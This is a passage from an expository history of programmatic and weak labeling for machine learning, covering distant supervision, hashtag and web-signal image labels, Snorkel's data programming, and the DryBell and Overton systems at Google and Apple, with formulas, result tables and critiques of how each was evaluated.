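Here z′ is the original set of choices, z\* is the corrected set, and φ counts the wording features associated with each relation. The update gives more weight to the wording behind the corrected choices and less to the wording behind the original ones. Training took about a minute, compared with six hours for the team's own version of the 2010 model. On 1,000 sentences the team labeled by hand, MultiR had a precision of 72.4% and found 51.9% of the true cases.

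MultiR could be much more accurate than its labels. Only 12% of the sentences matched to "place of birth" expressed it, yet MultiR was right about every sampled sentence it assigned to that relation. It found only a third of the true ones. But even the weaker assumption can fail. Almost none of the 424 sentences matched through Freebase to the relation between a country and its administrative divisions expressed it, and MultiR learned nothing useful about that relation. A sentence that names a country and one of its provinces usually conveys only that the province is in the country.

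The gaps in Freebase also distorted the tests. An easy way to score such a system is to hide some of the database's facts during training and count how many the system recovers. When MultiR was scored this way, its ten most confident extractions counted as errors were all true facts missing from Freebase. The labels and the answer key came from the same database, so the test was not an independent check.

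### Image labels from web signals and hashtags

Large firms took labels from their own data. Google used the web pages around each picture and the behavior of people who searched for it, and Facebook used the hashtags on Instagram. Engineers at both firms first trained a network on these huge, noisy datasets, a step called pretraining, and then fine-tuned it on labels from people.

*Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) described Google's JFT-300M, which was derived from the data behind the company's image search. An algorithm filtered more than a billion image-label pairs down to the 375 million that looked most reliable. For *Exploring the Limits of Weakly Supervised Pretraining* (2018), Mahajan, Girshick and colleagues collected public Instagram photos whose hashtags matched nouns in WordNet. They merged synonyms such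 as #brownbear and #ursusarctos and did almost no other cleaning.

| | JFT-300M | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 300 million | Up to 3.5 billion |
| Possible labels | 18,291 categories | Up to about 17,000 hashtags |
| Source of labels | Web signals, links between pages, user feedback | Hashtags on users' own posts |
| Wrong labels | About 20% | Not measured |
| Missing labels | Unknown | Unknown |
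| ImageNet accuracy without pretraining | 77.5% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet accuracy with pretraining | 79.2% | 85.4% |

The two gains are not directly comparable because Facebook's best network was far larger. That network was trained on 940 million images, fewer than the table's maximum, with 1,500 hashtags chosen to match ImageNet's categories. On the standard ImageNet test, well-chosen labels could help more than extra images.

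A 20% error rate in JFT-300M means about 75 million wrong labels. Some were wrong because the algorithm matched words without regard to the picture, confusing tortoises with tortoise-shell glasses. Sun and colleagues could not estimate how many correct labels were missing, since nobody had listed everything in each image. They filled some gaps with a hand-made hierarchy, so that every image labeled "apple" was also labeled "fruit". *Self-training with Noisy Student improves ImageNet classification* (2019) later reused JFT's images without these labels.

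Hashtags have a different weakness. The person who posts a photo chooses its hashtags to help others find it, rather than to answer a question about what it shows. *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models* (2022), a later study of the same approach, contrasts #cat, which describes a picture, with #repost, which does not. Users also don't tag most of what is visible in their photos.

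Because the true noise was hard to measure, Mahajan and colleagues added more by replacing some of the hashtags with others drawn at random, according to how common each one was. Replacing 10% lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, and replacing 25% lowered it by about two. The team concluded that label noise may be a limited problem at this scale. The result supports that view for random noise and agrees with the digit experiments of Rolnick and colleagues. It is much weaker evidence about errors that come from users' shared habits. If people who photograph a cat on a sofa almost never write #sofa, the omission recurs in millions of pictures, a pattern that random replacement does not imitate.

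Fine-tuning probably also hid some of the damage from noisy hashtags. Engineers first replaced the part of the network that chose among hashtags with a new one, trained on ImageNet's categories. The network kept what it had learned about shapes and textures and learned which names to use from human labels.

### Tracing an error to a rule

A requester could in principle ask a crowdworker why they had called a message harmless. No person decided that the sentence about the managing director expressed founding, but the engineer can fully explain the label. Freebase links McNamee to the firm, and the rule applies that relation to any sentence that names both, as this one does. Every label made this way amounts to level 4 on the scale described earlier.

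Labeling sentences by matching them to a database makes it easy to find the cause of a whole class of errors. Riedel and colleagues traced bad predictions about founders to the weight their model gave the phrase "director of", and traced that weight to the assumption that every matched sentence expresses the relation in the database. They could then change the assumption and retrain without relabeling any sentences by hand. Engineers could also add other label sources to override the database's labels, an approach that later systems made routine.

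Individual errors are harder to find because the rule gives the same justification for correctly labeled and mislabeled sentences, so someone still has to read them to tell them apart. The database can also be wrong, in which case the error traces back to the website or volunteer editor that supplied the fact.

### Datasets that outsiders could not check

Anyone could obtain Freebase and Wikipedia. Riedel and colleagues shared their newspaper data with Hoffmann's team, which put its own code, output and annotations online. The industrial image datasets were much less open. Google published neither JFT-300M nor the details of the algorithm that labeled it. Facebook explained its procedure, and anyone could browse Instagram by hashtag. But Mahajan and colleagues acknowledged that other groups could not identify the images used, download them in bulk or replicate the results.

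Outsiders had no access to JFT-300M, so they had to take figures such as the 20% error rate on trust, and even simple mistakes could go uncorrected. Sun and colleagues searched JFT-300M for near-copies of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, since a network might score well on images it had already seen. They found near-copies of 5,536, about 11%, and removing these barely changed the results. Mahajan and colleagues at Facebook later gave the overlap as 1.78%. They probably picked up the wrong number, because Sun and colleagues had reported 1.78% as the share with near-copies in ImageNet's own training set. The Facebook team could not check the figure by repeating the search.

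The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) withdrew a public dataset with similar labels, 80 Million Tiny Images, in 2020. Its makers at MIT had searched the web for nouns from WordNet and used each search word as the label. Two outside researchers, Abeba Birhane and Vinay Prabhu, audited the dataset and told its makers about the offensive labels before the withdrawal, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. In a statement quoted by The Next Web (2020), MIT blamed the automated procedure that had relied on WordNet's nouns. Facebook's hashtags also came from WordNet's nouns, but outsiders could not count how many of the 3.5 billion photos carried an offensive one.

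## Labels from programs, 2016 to 2019

In distant supervision, every label depended on a single rule. *Data Programming* (Ratner, De Sa and colleagues, 2016) let engineers write many rules, even conflicting ones, and used a statistical model to resolve the conflicts. Each rule is a labeling function, a short program that labels an example or abstains. It can search for a phrase, consult a database as Mintz and colleagues did, or pass on a crowdworker's vote.

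### From votes to training labels

Suppose an engineer writes three functions to detect harassment and runs them on the message "Great work as always. Maybe let an adult check it next time."

| Function | Rule | Accuracy | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes if the message treats the reader as a child, otherwise no | 90% | Yes |
| 2 | Yes if it contains a swear word, otherwise no | 60% | No |
| 3 | Yes if it contains no thanks or praise, otherwise no | 60% | No |

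Running the functions over a dataset produces a matrix of votes, with one row per message and one column per function. A yes is 1, a no is −1, and an abstention is 0. These three functions always vote, but most real ones often abstain.

At this point the engineer has the votes but not the accuracies. To estimate them, the method assumes a simple process behind each row. The message has a true label Y, which is yes or no with equal probability. Function i votes with probability βᵢ, and its vote is right with probability αᵢ. If the functions err independently, a row of votes Λ and a true label Y occur together with probability

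P(Λ, Y) = ½ × Πᵢ qᵢ

where qᵢ is βᵢαᵢ for a right vote, βᵢ(1 − αᵢ) for a wrong one and 1 − βᵢ for an abstention. Since nobody knows Y, the method adds up the probabilities for both possible labels. It then searches for the values of α and β that make the observed votes as likely as possible:

(α̂, β̂) = arg max Σₓ log [P(Λ(x), Y = 1) + P(Λ(x), Y = −1)]

It maximizes the log marginal likelihood. The model is close to Dawid and Skene's, with programs in place of workers.

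The functions' accuracies can be inferred from how often they agree. Two independent functions with accuracies a and b agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). If three independent functions have accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60%, the first agrees with each of the others on 58% of messages, and the second and third agree with each other on 52%. No other accuracies produce those three rates if every function is better than chance.

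The accuracies then determine how much each vote counts. A majority vote would label the message harmless. The weighted model multiplies the odds:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 mean that the message is harassment with probability 0.8. This probability is the training label.

In the last step, the engineer trains an ordinary classifier on these labels with a "noise-aware" loss, which averages the loss over both possible answers. If p(x) is the probability of a yes, f(x) the features of the message and w the classifier's weights, the loss is

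L(w) = (1/|S|) Σₓ [p(x) log(1 + e^(−w·f(x))) + (1 − p(x)) log(1 + e^(w·f(x)))] + ρ‖w‖²

Here |S| is the number of messages, and ρ sets a penalty on large weights. For the message above, the part in brackets is lowest when the classifier also gives a probability of 0.8, so training preserves the uncertainty in the label.

### What the theorem guarantees

Ratner and colleagues proved that unlabeled examples can reduce error as fast as hand-labeled ones. The simplest version of the theorem has five conditions:

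- The functions err independently once the true label is fixed, and the model above describes their votes exactly.
- Each function votes on 30% to 50% of examples and is right 80% to 90% of the time.
- There are at least 2,000 functions.
- Among examples with the same votes, the features give no further information about the true label.
- The training procedure gets within χ, on average, of the lowest possible noise-aware loss.

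Let m be the number of functions and ε the error the engineer will accept. If the number of unlabeled examples satisfies

|S| ≥ (356 / ε²) log(m / 3ε)

then, on average,

‖α̂ − α\*‖² ≤ mε² and l(ŵ) − min l(w) ≤ χ + ε / (27ρ)

The first bound means a typical accuracy estimate is off by no more than about ε. The same bound holds for β. The second limits how far the classifier's loss on the true labels can exceed the best possible. With 2,000 functions and an ε of 0.1, the theorem requires about 313,000 examples. Halving ε requires slightly more than four times as many examples, but no more functions.

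The team's applications used between 7 and 146 functions, far fewer than 2,000. A conference reviewer, whose comments appear in NIPS's *Data Programming* (2016), questioned that number and doubted the fourth condition, because functions are unlikely to be equally reliable on all inputs. For example, a rule about swearing fails far more often on sarcastic messages than on others, even when the votes look the same. A second theorem drops the minimum of 2,000 and allows functions to depend on one another, but the engineer must specify which ones are linked, and the votes must usually leave little doubt about the label.

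### Experiments and the Snorkel system

The 2016 experiments covered three tasks in extracting relations from text. Earlier versions of these systems ran the same functions in a fixed order and kept the first label, and experts often needed weeks to tune them. Modeling the functions' votes instead raised the F1 score in all six comparisons, by 0.5 to 4.9 points. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's findings that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. On news articles, F1 rose from 35.1 to 37.0, a score that would have won a 2014 competition.

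In *Snorkel*, Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) turned the method into an open-source system and tested it on six tasks. The scores are F1 unless the table gives another measure. Google later adapted the system as Snorkel DryBell.

| Task | Functions | Earlier rules or database labels | Snorkel | Hand labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical reactions in research abstracts | 16 | 17.6 | 54.1 | None |
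| Pain levels in medical notes | 24 | 72.2 | 81.4 | None |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 33 | 29.4 | 45.3 | 47.3 |
| Married couples in the news | 11 | 15.4 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| Abnormal chest X-rays (area under the curve) | 18 | None | 72.0 | 76.2 |
| Sentiment of tweets about weather (accuracy) | 102 | None | 65.6 | 68.8 |

In the last task, each "function" was a crowdworker. For the X-rays, the functions processed radiologists' written reports, and the resulting labels trained a network that took only the images as input. The classifier could also handle cases that the functions didn't cover. None of the 33 functions for chemicals and diseases labeled a sentence about myasthenia gravis "presenting as weakness after magnesium administration", but the classifier correctly identified magnesium as the cause.

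Estimating accuracies contributed only part of the gain. When the team trained the same classifiers on an unweighted average of the votes, scores fell by 0.5 to 5.5 points. Weighting matters little when few functions vote on each example, because they rarely conflict. It also matters little when very many vote, because the majority is usually right. Snorkel therefore estimates how much weighting could help and uses a majority vote if the gain would be very small.

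One of the 2016 reviewers had asked what researchers could have achieved if they had spent their eight hours at a hackathon labeling by hand. The Snorkel team's user study partly answers this. Researchers, mostly from biomedical fields, had 2.5 hours at a workshop to write functions for the task about married couples. The team compared the researchers' 14 models with models that were each trained on 2,500 crowdworker labels, about as many as one person could produce in seven hours at 10 seconds per label. The models trained on crowdworker labels averaged 20.9. The researchers' models averaged 30.4, and eight of the 14 matched or beat those trained on crowdworker labels.

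The comparison favors Snorkel in some ways. The paper describes the researchers as 2.8 times faster, which matches 7 hours divided by 2.5 and leaves out the rest of a seven-hour day of instruction. The researchers also had skeleton code and a small set of labeled examples for checking their functions. Only about 8% of the sentences described a married couple, so 2,500 labels would include around 200 positive examples. When positives are rare, a rule that finds them has an unusually large advantage over labeling randomly chosen sentences.

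### Functions that repeat each other

Data programming estimates the accuracy of every label source, so an engineer can spot a weak labeling function. But these estimates can be badly wrong if functions make the same errors. Snorkel also sorts the final model's mistakes on labeled examples into false positives and false negatives, which the engineer can read before editing a function and rerunning the pipeline.

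Suppose function 3 searched for the same swear words as function 2, but in their dictionary forms. The two would vote the same way, so the second "no" vote would add no information. The correct odds are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 6, or a probability of 0.86. A model that treats functions 2 and 3 as independent gives 0.80.

That error is small because the example takes the accuracies as known. If the model has to estimate them from the votes, the copies cause a much larger error. Functions 2 and 3 now agree on every message, and function 1 still agrees with each of them on 58%. A model that assumes independence fits these rates best by estimating that the copies are right 100% of the time and function 1 only 58%. It would then assign a 100% probability to the message being harmless.

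Ratner and colleagues give a similar example with ten functions. Five always vote together and are right half the time, while the other five are independent and 99% accurate. The model estimates the first group's accuracy at 100% and the second's at 50%. *Learning the Structure of Generative Models without Labeled Data* (Bach, He and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar problem in practice. In one collaborator's application, every function that checked the words of a sentence was paired with one that checked their dictionary forms, and the results suffered badly.

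The remedy Bach and colleagues proposed, structure learning, detects linked functions from the votes alone. For each function j, it fits a model that predicts j's votes from all the others:

minimize −log P(Λⱼ | Λ of the other functions) + ε Σ|θ|

The true label is still unknown, so the method again sums over both possible values. Each θ is the strength of one possible dependency, and ε here sets a penalty that pushes weak ones to zero. If function 3 helps predict function 2 even after the model accounts for the true label, the method keeps the dependency between them. With 100 functions, the method took 15 seconds, while estimating every possible correlation took more than 40 minutes.

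One disease-tagging task had 233 functions, many of which searched overlapping parts of the same medical vocabulary. Structure learning found 315 correlations among them and raised F1 from 66.3 to 68.9. The average gain over three tasks was 1.5 points. Bach and colleagues also added copies of a function that voted at random. The independent model's confidence in the copies increased with their number, while structure learning identified them as correlated.

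Finding links among three or more functions from their votes takes much more data than finding links between two. *Inferring Generative Model Structure with Static Analysis* (Varma, He and colleagues, 2017) presents Coral, which analyzes the functions' code instead of their votes. In one example, one function labels a bone tumor by its perimeter, and another uses a ratio calculated from perimeter and brightness. Coral traces each input back through the code, finds that both depend on perimeter, and builds that link into the model.

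On two tasks with images and videos, where several functions shared inputs, Coral raised F1 by 2.9 and 3.8 points over a model that assumed independence. Structure learning gave no improvement on either. But measurements can be correlated even when separate code computes them, as a tumor's area and perimeter tend to be. In a mammogram task, each of the six functions used a different measurement, so the code contained no links. Structure learning outperformed Coral there until the team added correlations between the measurements, which brought Coral level with it. If Stanford DAWN used the same images, the lack of shared code would explain why mammograms were the exception in its early results.

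### Where a function fails, and why someone wrote it

A single accuracy for each function hides the cases where it does unusually badly. Varma, He and colleagues (2016), in *Socratic Learning*, look for those cases by comparing two sets of labels for the same data: those from the combined votes and those predicted by the classifier trained on them. The classifier sees the whole input, so it may pick up patterns that the functions miss. The method finds a few features of the input that best predict where the two sets disagree. It then lets each function's weight change with those features:

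weight of function i on example x = φᵢ + Σₖ Wₖᵢ xₖ

Here φᵢ is the function's usual weight, xₖ is 1 if feature k is present and −1 if not, and Wₖᵢ is the adjustment.

In the disease-tagging task, one function rejected possible disease names if the word "anesthesia" appeared nearby. The method detected that this rule was less accurate when the text also contained "induction of". Biomedical experts confirmed this and explained that reports of surgery often name possible diseases. Across the tests, final scores were 0.9 to 3.3 points higher than with a model that gave each function a single accuracy. When the experts edited their rules based on such findings, scores on the biomedical tasks rose by up to another 1.15 points. The method depends on disagreement, so it cannot detect a function's mistake that the classifier has learned perfectly.

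Babble Labble, which Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, builds labeling functions from people's explanations. Annotators label an example and explain the choice in a sentence, such as "True, because the phrase 'her husband' is within three words of person 2." A parser turns each sentence into several possible labeling functions. Filters then discard any that mislabel the annotator's own example, give every example the same label or duplicate another function. The remaining functions vote on the unlabeled data, as in data programming.

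| Task | F1 with 30 explanations | F1 with hand labels alone |
|---|---|---|
| Married couples | 50.1 | 41.8 with 3,000 labels, 55.0 with 10,000 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 41.9 with 1,000 labels |
| Protein interactions | 47.3 | 46.8 with 150 labels |

Thirty explanations took about as long to collect as 60 labels. But the team used 773 to 2,796 hand-labeled examples per task to choose the training settings for both methods, so the explanations did not fully replace hand labels. For the disease task, the explanations were English translations of existing code.

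A correctly parsed explanation can still be a bad rule. One annotator wrote that two people were married because "husband" came right before the first person's name. The resulting function was right only 13.6% of the time. Changing "first" to "second" raised its accuracy to 66.2%. When "husband" comes before the first person's name, that man is probably often married to someone mentioned earlier, not to the second person named.

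### Are programs easier to audit than hand labels?

*Hand Labeling Considered Harmful*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, argues that labels from programs are easier to audit and update than labels from people. The essay discloses that one of its authors was the chief executive of Watchful, a company that sold weak supervision tools. To find out why a person chose a label, an auditor has to ask that person, who may be anonymous or may have left the company. If a labeling function chose the label, the auditor can read the rule. If the data later change, an engineer can edit the function instead of paying for new labels.

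This argument is sound for tracing a known error. Labels produced by readable code are at level 4 of the transparency scale, which hand labels reach only if the labelers record their reasons, as Babble Labble's annotators did.

Finding an unknown error is harder. The essay's example, a rule that surgery probably took place if a medical transcript contains the word "anaesthesia", looks sensible. So did the rule about anesthesia in the disease-tagging task, but experts who had spent several weeks refining their functions still missed the cases in which it failed. People can see what a rule does by reading it, but they need examples with trusted labels to measure how often it is wrong. The Snorkel team used hundreds or thousands of these examples per task for development and testing.

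An engineer's mistaken belief can also affect more labels than a crowdworker's. A crowdworker who counts only swearing as harassment mislabels some of the messages they see, and other workers may outvote them. A function based on the same belief can vote on millions of messages. If one engineer writes ten such functions, structure learning can detect that their votes are correlated, but the votes alone can't show that the belief is wrong. The same is true when crowdworkers share a bias.

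The essay also cites ImageNet's error rate of 5.8% as a reason to stop labeling by hand. Single labeling functions are usually much less accurate than that. Ratner and colleagues assume accuracies of 62% to 82% by default when calculating whether Snorkel should weight the functions. Combining functions helps a great deal, but hand labels did as well or better in all four Snorkel tasks that included them. The stronger argument for programs is that an engineer can correct a whole class of errors at once.

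Even that advantage applies only to labels from readable rules. Snorkel accepts existing classifiers as labeling functions, and these may be as hard to inspect as a crowdworker's reasoning. The final network also classifies sentences on which no function voted, as it did with one about magnesium and myasthenia gravis. It classified that sentence correctly, but if it had been wrong, the engineer would have had no vote to trace and no single line of code to correct.

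## Programmatic labels in production at Google and Apple, 2018 to 2020

In the published tests of Snorkel, people wrote most of the labeling functions from scratch, one task at a time. Large firms could also use their existing classifiers, databases and rules as labeling functions. *Snorkel DryBell* (Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of Snorkel that Google built around such resources. *Overton* (Ré, Niu and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that Apple built to manage labels from many sources and the models trained on them. Christopher Ré, a Stanford researcher who helped create Snorkel, co-wrote both papers, so they are not independent accounts.

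### Why the firms wanted fewer hand labels

One Google team maintained more than 100 classifiers, each with its own training data. One classifier detected content that mentioned a certain category of products, and the company later expanded that category to include accessories and parts. Any item correctly labeled "no" under the old definition might mention an accessory, so the team had to relabel all of those items or discard them. Bach and colleagues found that even using the old "yes" labels slightly lowered the new classifier's F1, perhaps because they covered so few accessories.

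Collecting new labels could take months. In slides also titled *Snorkel DryBell*, Bach, Rodriguez and colleagues say the team's default procedure for a new topic was to collect hundreds of thousands of them. Ré's *Theory & Systems for Weak Supervision* puts the cost of manual labels at $10 to $100 an hour and that of programmatic labels at $0.10 an hour. The second figure seems to cover only computing, since it is far below the wage of an engineer who writes labeling functions.

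Privacy was another reason to use programmatic labels. *Anatomy of a Privacy-Safe Large-Scale Information Extraction System Over Email* describes Juicer, which extracts details such as departure times and bill payments from the mail of more than a billion Gmail users. Its developers are not allowed to look at individual emails, so they cannot label them by hand. Some Apple products had no hand-labeled training data, which Ré and colleagues consider important where privacy matters. But a rule against reading users' messages also prevents the simplest audit, which is to have a person read a message and check its label.

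### Existing models and databases as label sources

Google kept the details of its tasks confidential, so Bach and colleagues explain their method with a substitute task, deciding whether a headline is about celebrities. Google already had a model that finds people's names in text. A labeling function can run this model and vote no if the headline names nobody. If the headline names someone, the function abstains, since most people in the news are not celebrities. A second function votes yes if the headline mentions a celebrity listed in Google's Knowledge Graph, a large database of facts. A third fetches the linked page with a web crawler and votes yes if it mentions many celebrities.

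The real tasks used similar sources:

- **Topics.** The team needed to detect content about a newly important topic. A developer wrote ten functions for 684,000 items that a keyword filter had selected. The functions used web addresses, names in the text and an existing model that sorted content into broad subjects. Those subjects were too broad to identify the topic, but they could rule out unrelated content.
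- **Products.** For the category that now included accessories, a developer wrote eight functions for 6.5 million items. Some looked for keywords, and the Knowledge Graph supplied translations of the keywords in ten languages. The broad subject model again ruled out unrelated items.
- **Events.** The team wanted to detect certain events on two Google platforms as they happened. It used 140 sources, most of which already existed: rules, smaller models, and models based on graphs of how entities were related.

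Functions that call existing models are harder to inspect than plain rules. If the model that finds names misses an unusual one, the function will vote no on a celebrity story even though its own code is correct.

### From slow sources to a fast classifier

Many of the sources were too slow, expensive or private to consult every time a product needed a decision. Bach and colleagues call such sources "non-servable". DryBell uses them only to prepare training data:

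1. It runs the labeling functions on stored items, where a delay does no harm.
2. It combines the votes into a probability for each item, as Snorkel does.
3. It trains a classifier to predict those probabilities from signals that are cheap and fast enough for live use.
4. Engineers put only the classifier into the product.

In the event task, the sources relied on aggregate statistics and relationship graphs, so they detected events only after a delay. The classifier used only the details available as the event occurred, and it had to learn which of them predicted the label that the slower sources would produce later.

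When the live classifier makes a mistake, an engineer can run the labeling functions on the same item. If their combined label is also wrong, the fault probably lies in a function or its weight. If the combined label is right, the classifier may lack the signals it needs or may have seen too few similar examples. This test works best when the sources the functions use have not changed since training. If a web page has new text, or another team has updated the model that finds names, the functions may vote differently than they did when they labeled the training data.

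### What the published scores mean

For the topic and product tasks, Google withheld the actual F1 scores and published relative ones:

relative F1 = 100 × (F1 of the system) / (F1 of the baseline)

The baseline was the same type of classifier trained on a hand-labeled development set, which the developer also used while writing the functions. A score of 117.5 therefore means an F1 17.5% higher than the baseline's. Outsiders cannot tell whether F1 rose from, say, 0.40 to 0.47 or from 0.80 to 0.94.

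| | Topics | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabeled items | 684,000 | 6.5 million |
| Labeling functions | 10 | 8 |
| Baseline, trained on the development set | 100 | 100 |
| DryBell with fast sources only | 86.1 | 62.5 |
| DryBell with all sources, equally weighted | 109.0 | 103.2 |
| DryBell with all sources, weighted by estimated accuracy | 117.5 | 105.2 |
| Hand labels needed to match DryBell | About 80,000 | About 12,000 |

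Adding the slow sources made the largest difference, raising F1 by 36.4% for topics and 68.2% for products, an average of 52%. With only pattern-matching rules, the classifiers did worse than the baselines. They found more of the relevant items, but their precision was only 51% of the baseline's for topics and 38% for products. With the slow sources, precision rose to about the baseline's level and recall fell somewhat. The slow sources apparently helped mainly by identifying items that matched a keyword but did not belong. Weighting the functions by estimated accuracy raised F1 by only 7.7% for topics and 1.9% for products.

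Classifiers trained on enough hand labels still scored higher than those trained with DryBell, by 4.6 F1 points for topics with 175,000 hand labels and by 5.1 points for products with 50,000. Choosing between the two methods then depends on whether the extra accuracy is worth the cost and time of hand labeling.

On the product task, about 12,000 hand-labeled training examples matched DryBell's score of 105.2, yet the 14,000 examples in the development set produced only the baseline score of 100. Bach and colleagues do not explain the gap, but the team may have chosen or labeled the two sets differently. If the development set was unusually poor training material, the baseline was too easy to beat. The comparison with 12,000 and 80,000 labels is more informative because it does not depend on that baseline.

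### Finding bad sources among 140

Nobody knew how good all 140 sources in the event task were. Checking each one by hand and deciding how much to trust it would have been a large project. The engineers discovered low-quality sources through DryBell's accuracy estimates, then fixed or removed them.

This debugs labels by repairing their sources, but Bach and colleagues do not report how many sources were bad, what was wrong with them or how much the repairs improved the classifier.

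Removing a source because of its low estimated accuracy is also risky, because functions that err together can make accurate, independent ones look poor, as in the ten-function example from the previous section. Google's 140 sources included many models and rules from the same company, some of which may have used the same data. Bach and colleagues describe a statistical model that assumes independent errors, and they leave correlations between functions to future work. *Harnessing Organizational Knowledge for Machine Learning* (Ratner and Xia, 2019), Google's announcement of the system, instead describes a method that accounts for correlations. It is unclear which version produced the estimates for the event task. Either way, an engineer should read some of the events on which a low-rated source disagrees with the others before removing it.

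For this task, the team compared DryBell with a simpler rule that labeled an event positive if any source flagged it. The network trained on DryBell's labels found 58% more events of interest, and their quality was 4.5% higher on an internal measure that Google did not describe. The simpler rule is a weak baseline, because one bad source among 140 can mislabel an event even if all the others are right. The network trained on its labels made nearly every prediction with almost complete confidence. An equally weighted average of the sources would have been a harder baseline, since DryBell beat it by much less in the other two tasks.

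### Rules that software found in older labels

Suri, Chanda and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Organizational Resources to Adapt Models to New Data Modalities*, went further at Google and had software write the labeling functions. Typically, a moderation team had classifiers for one kind of post, such as text, and needed one for another, such as images or video. Because it is hard to write rules for an image's pixels, the researchers described both kinds of post with the same features, such as their topic, the objects mentioned or shown, and how often other users had reported the person posting.

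Software then searched the old hand-labeled posts for feature values that were more common among violations. Each value became a labeling function for the new posts. For example, if users with many reports had often written abusive text, a high number of reports could become a vote to label an image as a violation. The search took minutes on tens of millions of examples. Because these functions found clear violations more easily than borderline cases, the team also spread labels from old posts to new ones with similar features.

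Across five classification tasks at Google, the method cut development time from months to weeks or days. It used 7.4 million unlabeled images and 25 million old text labels to match classifiers trained on up to 750,000 hand-labeled images. The method still relied on human labor, because people had produced those 25 million labels for earlier work.

An engineer can read a mined rule, but it has no author who can explain its purpose. The rule about reported users might reflect real abuse or campaigns in which people reported someone they disliked. To find out which, the engineer has to check the old text labels, and possibly the instructions their labelers followed. The record of an image's label therefore has to include the dataset from which the software mined the rule.

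Gmail's engineers used an older information extraction system to label the training data for its replacement. *Migrating a Privacy-Safe Information Extraction System to a Software 2.0 Design* (Vo, 2020) describes how they trained models on the output of hand-written extraction rules and then replaced the rules with the models. The new system had better precision and recall, needed less code and was easier to maintain. But the rules produced the training labels, so engineers who delete them after the switch can no longer find out why an old label was wrong or produce a corrected set.

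### Source tags and slices in Overton

Apple's Overton stores labels from different sources side by side. In a shorter version of the Overton paper, Ré, Niu and colleagues (2020) give an example record for the question "How tall is the president of the united states?" Two automatic sources and crowdworkers had each labeled what the user wanted to know and which entity the question concerned.

| Source tag | What the user wants to know | Entity |
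|---|---|---|
| weak1 | President | U.S. state |
| weak2 | Height | President, as a title |
| crowd | Height | United States |

Overton keeps all six labels and weights them by source, using methods from Snorkel. If the product misunderstands questions about height, an engineer can check whether one source produced the bad labels. Engineers can also tag examples with the date or method of labeling and get separate accuracy figures for each tag. They can record the origin of example questions they invent for a new feature. This corresponds to level 3 of the transparency scale, and to level 4 where the tag leads to readable code.

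Apple's software filtered and altered even the human labels, which carry the "crowd" tag, for privacy and quality control. A wrong label with this tag could therefore come from a worker or from later processing, and an engineer needs the label from before and after processing to tell which.

Overton also lets engineers define slices, which are subsets of the data that matter to the product, such as questions about nutrition. A feature shown in an advertisement may account for only 0.1% of questions, so a serious failure there would barely change the overall accuracy. Overton reports accuracy on each slice, and the engineer then decides which labels to correct or add. It also gives the model extra capacity to learn each slice. In one product, this raised F1 by more than 50 points on a rare group of ambiguous questions with the same training data, so the existing labels were evidently good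 enough and paying to relabel that group would have been wasteful.

Four products using Overton made fewer errors than the systems they replaced. "Weak supervision" here covers labels from programs and other automatic sources.

| Resources of the product team | Reduction in errors | Share of supervision that was weak |
|---|---|---|
| High | 65% | 80% |
| Medium | 82% | 96% |
| Medium | 72% | 98% |
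| Low | 40% | 99% |

Automatic labels were a clear majority, even for the product with tens of engineers and large existing training sets. The table does not show how much of the improvement came from them, because the older systems also had different models and Overton trained one model on several related tasks at once, which Ré and colleagues consider critical to the gains. In a separate test that better isolates the effect of the amount of data, going from about 30,000 weakly labeled examples to about a million raised quality by at least 12% on two tasks and by 5% on a third.

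### The missing model versions

Ré and colleagues acknowledge that Overton did not support model versioning, which they call "likely a design oversight". Versioning means storing each release of a model under its own identifier, so that engineers can tell which release produced a result and run that release again. Without it, engineers have trouble comparing a product's current behavior with its behavior a month earlier.

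When one model labels data for another, a source tag that doesn't identify the model's version can hide where the labels came from. For example, a model tagged "weak1" might produce labels that are 95% accurate, then only 75% accurate after a team retrains it. If each version supplied half of the labels, their average accuracy would be 85%. A system that estimates one accuracy per tag would give too little weight to the earlier labels and too much to the later ones. An engineer who noticed this could not discard only the later labels unless they had a date tag and someone knew when the model had changed.

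The same omission prevents an engineer from reproducing old labels. A labeling function that searches for a word gives the same answers until someone edits its code, but one that calls a model may change its answers even if nobody has edited it. To reproduce that function's labels, an engineer needs the code, the input, the exact release of the model and any database the model consulted. Ré and colleagues do not discuss whether other tools at Apple recorded this information.

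### Human labels kept for validation

Both firms still used people to check the results. Apple's annotators and engineers maintained test sets by hand, even for products whose training labels were all automatic. These sets were orders of magnitude smaller than the training sets. Google had about 11,000 hand-labeled examples each for development and testing on the topic task, and about 14,000 for development and 13,000 for testing on the product task.

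The product task used about 27,000 human labels for development and testing, and avoided collecting 12,000 more for training. A project with hand-labeled training data would also need development and test labels, so the method saved only training labels. It saved far more of them on the topic task than on the product task.

A test sample labeled by a person can expose an error that all the labeling functions share, such as treating a phone case as a phone. The person has to label the sample without seeing the functions' answers, because they might otherwise accept those answers.

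Even a large test set can contain few examples of a rare category. Only 0.86% of Google's test examples for the topic task were positive, or about 95 of 11,000. If a classifier found 70% of them, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. A random sample of 11,000 questions would include only about 11 from a slice that makes up 0.1% of questions, so engineers have to collect more deliberately, which they can do only for slices they have thought of. Test labels also go out of date. When Google added accessories to its product category, an old test set would have become as unreliable as the old training set, and editing a labeling function would not have fixed it.

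### Interviews about neglected data work

The accounts of DryBell and Overton come from people who built the systems and had good reasons to take labels seriously. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, found very different conditions elsewhere. Between May and July 2020, the Google Research team interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa who worked on high-stakes problems such as cancer detection, loans and landslides.

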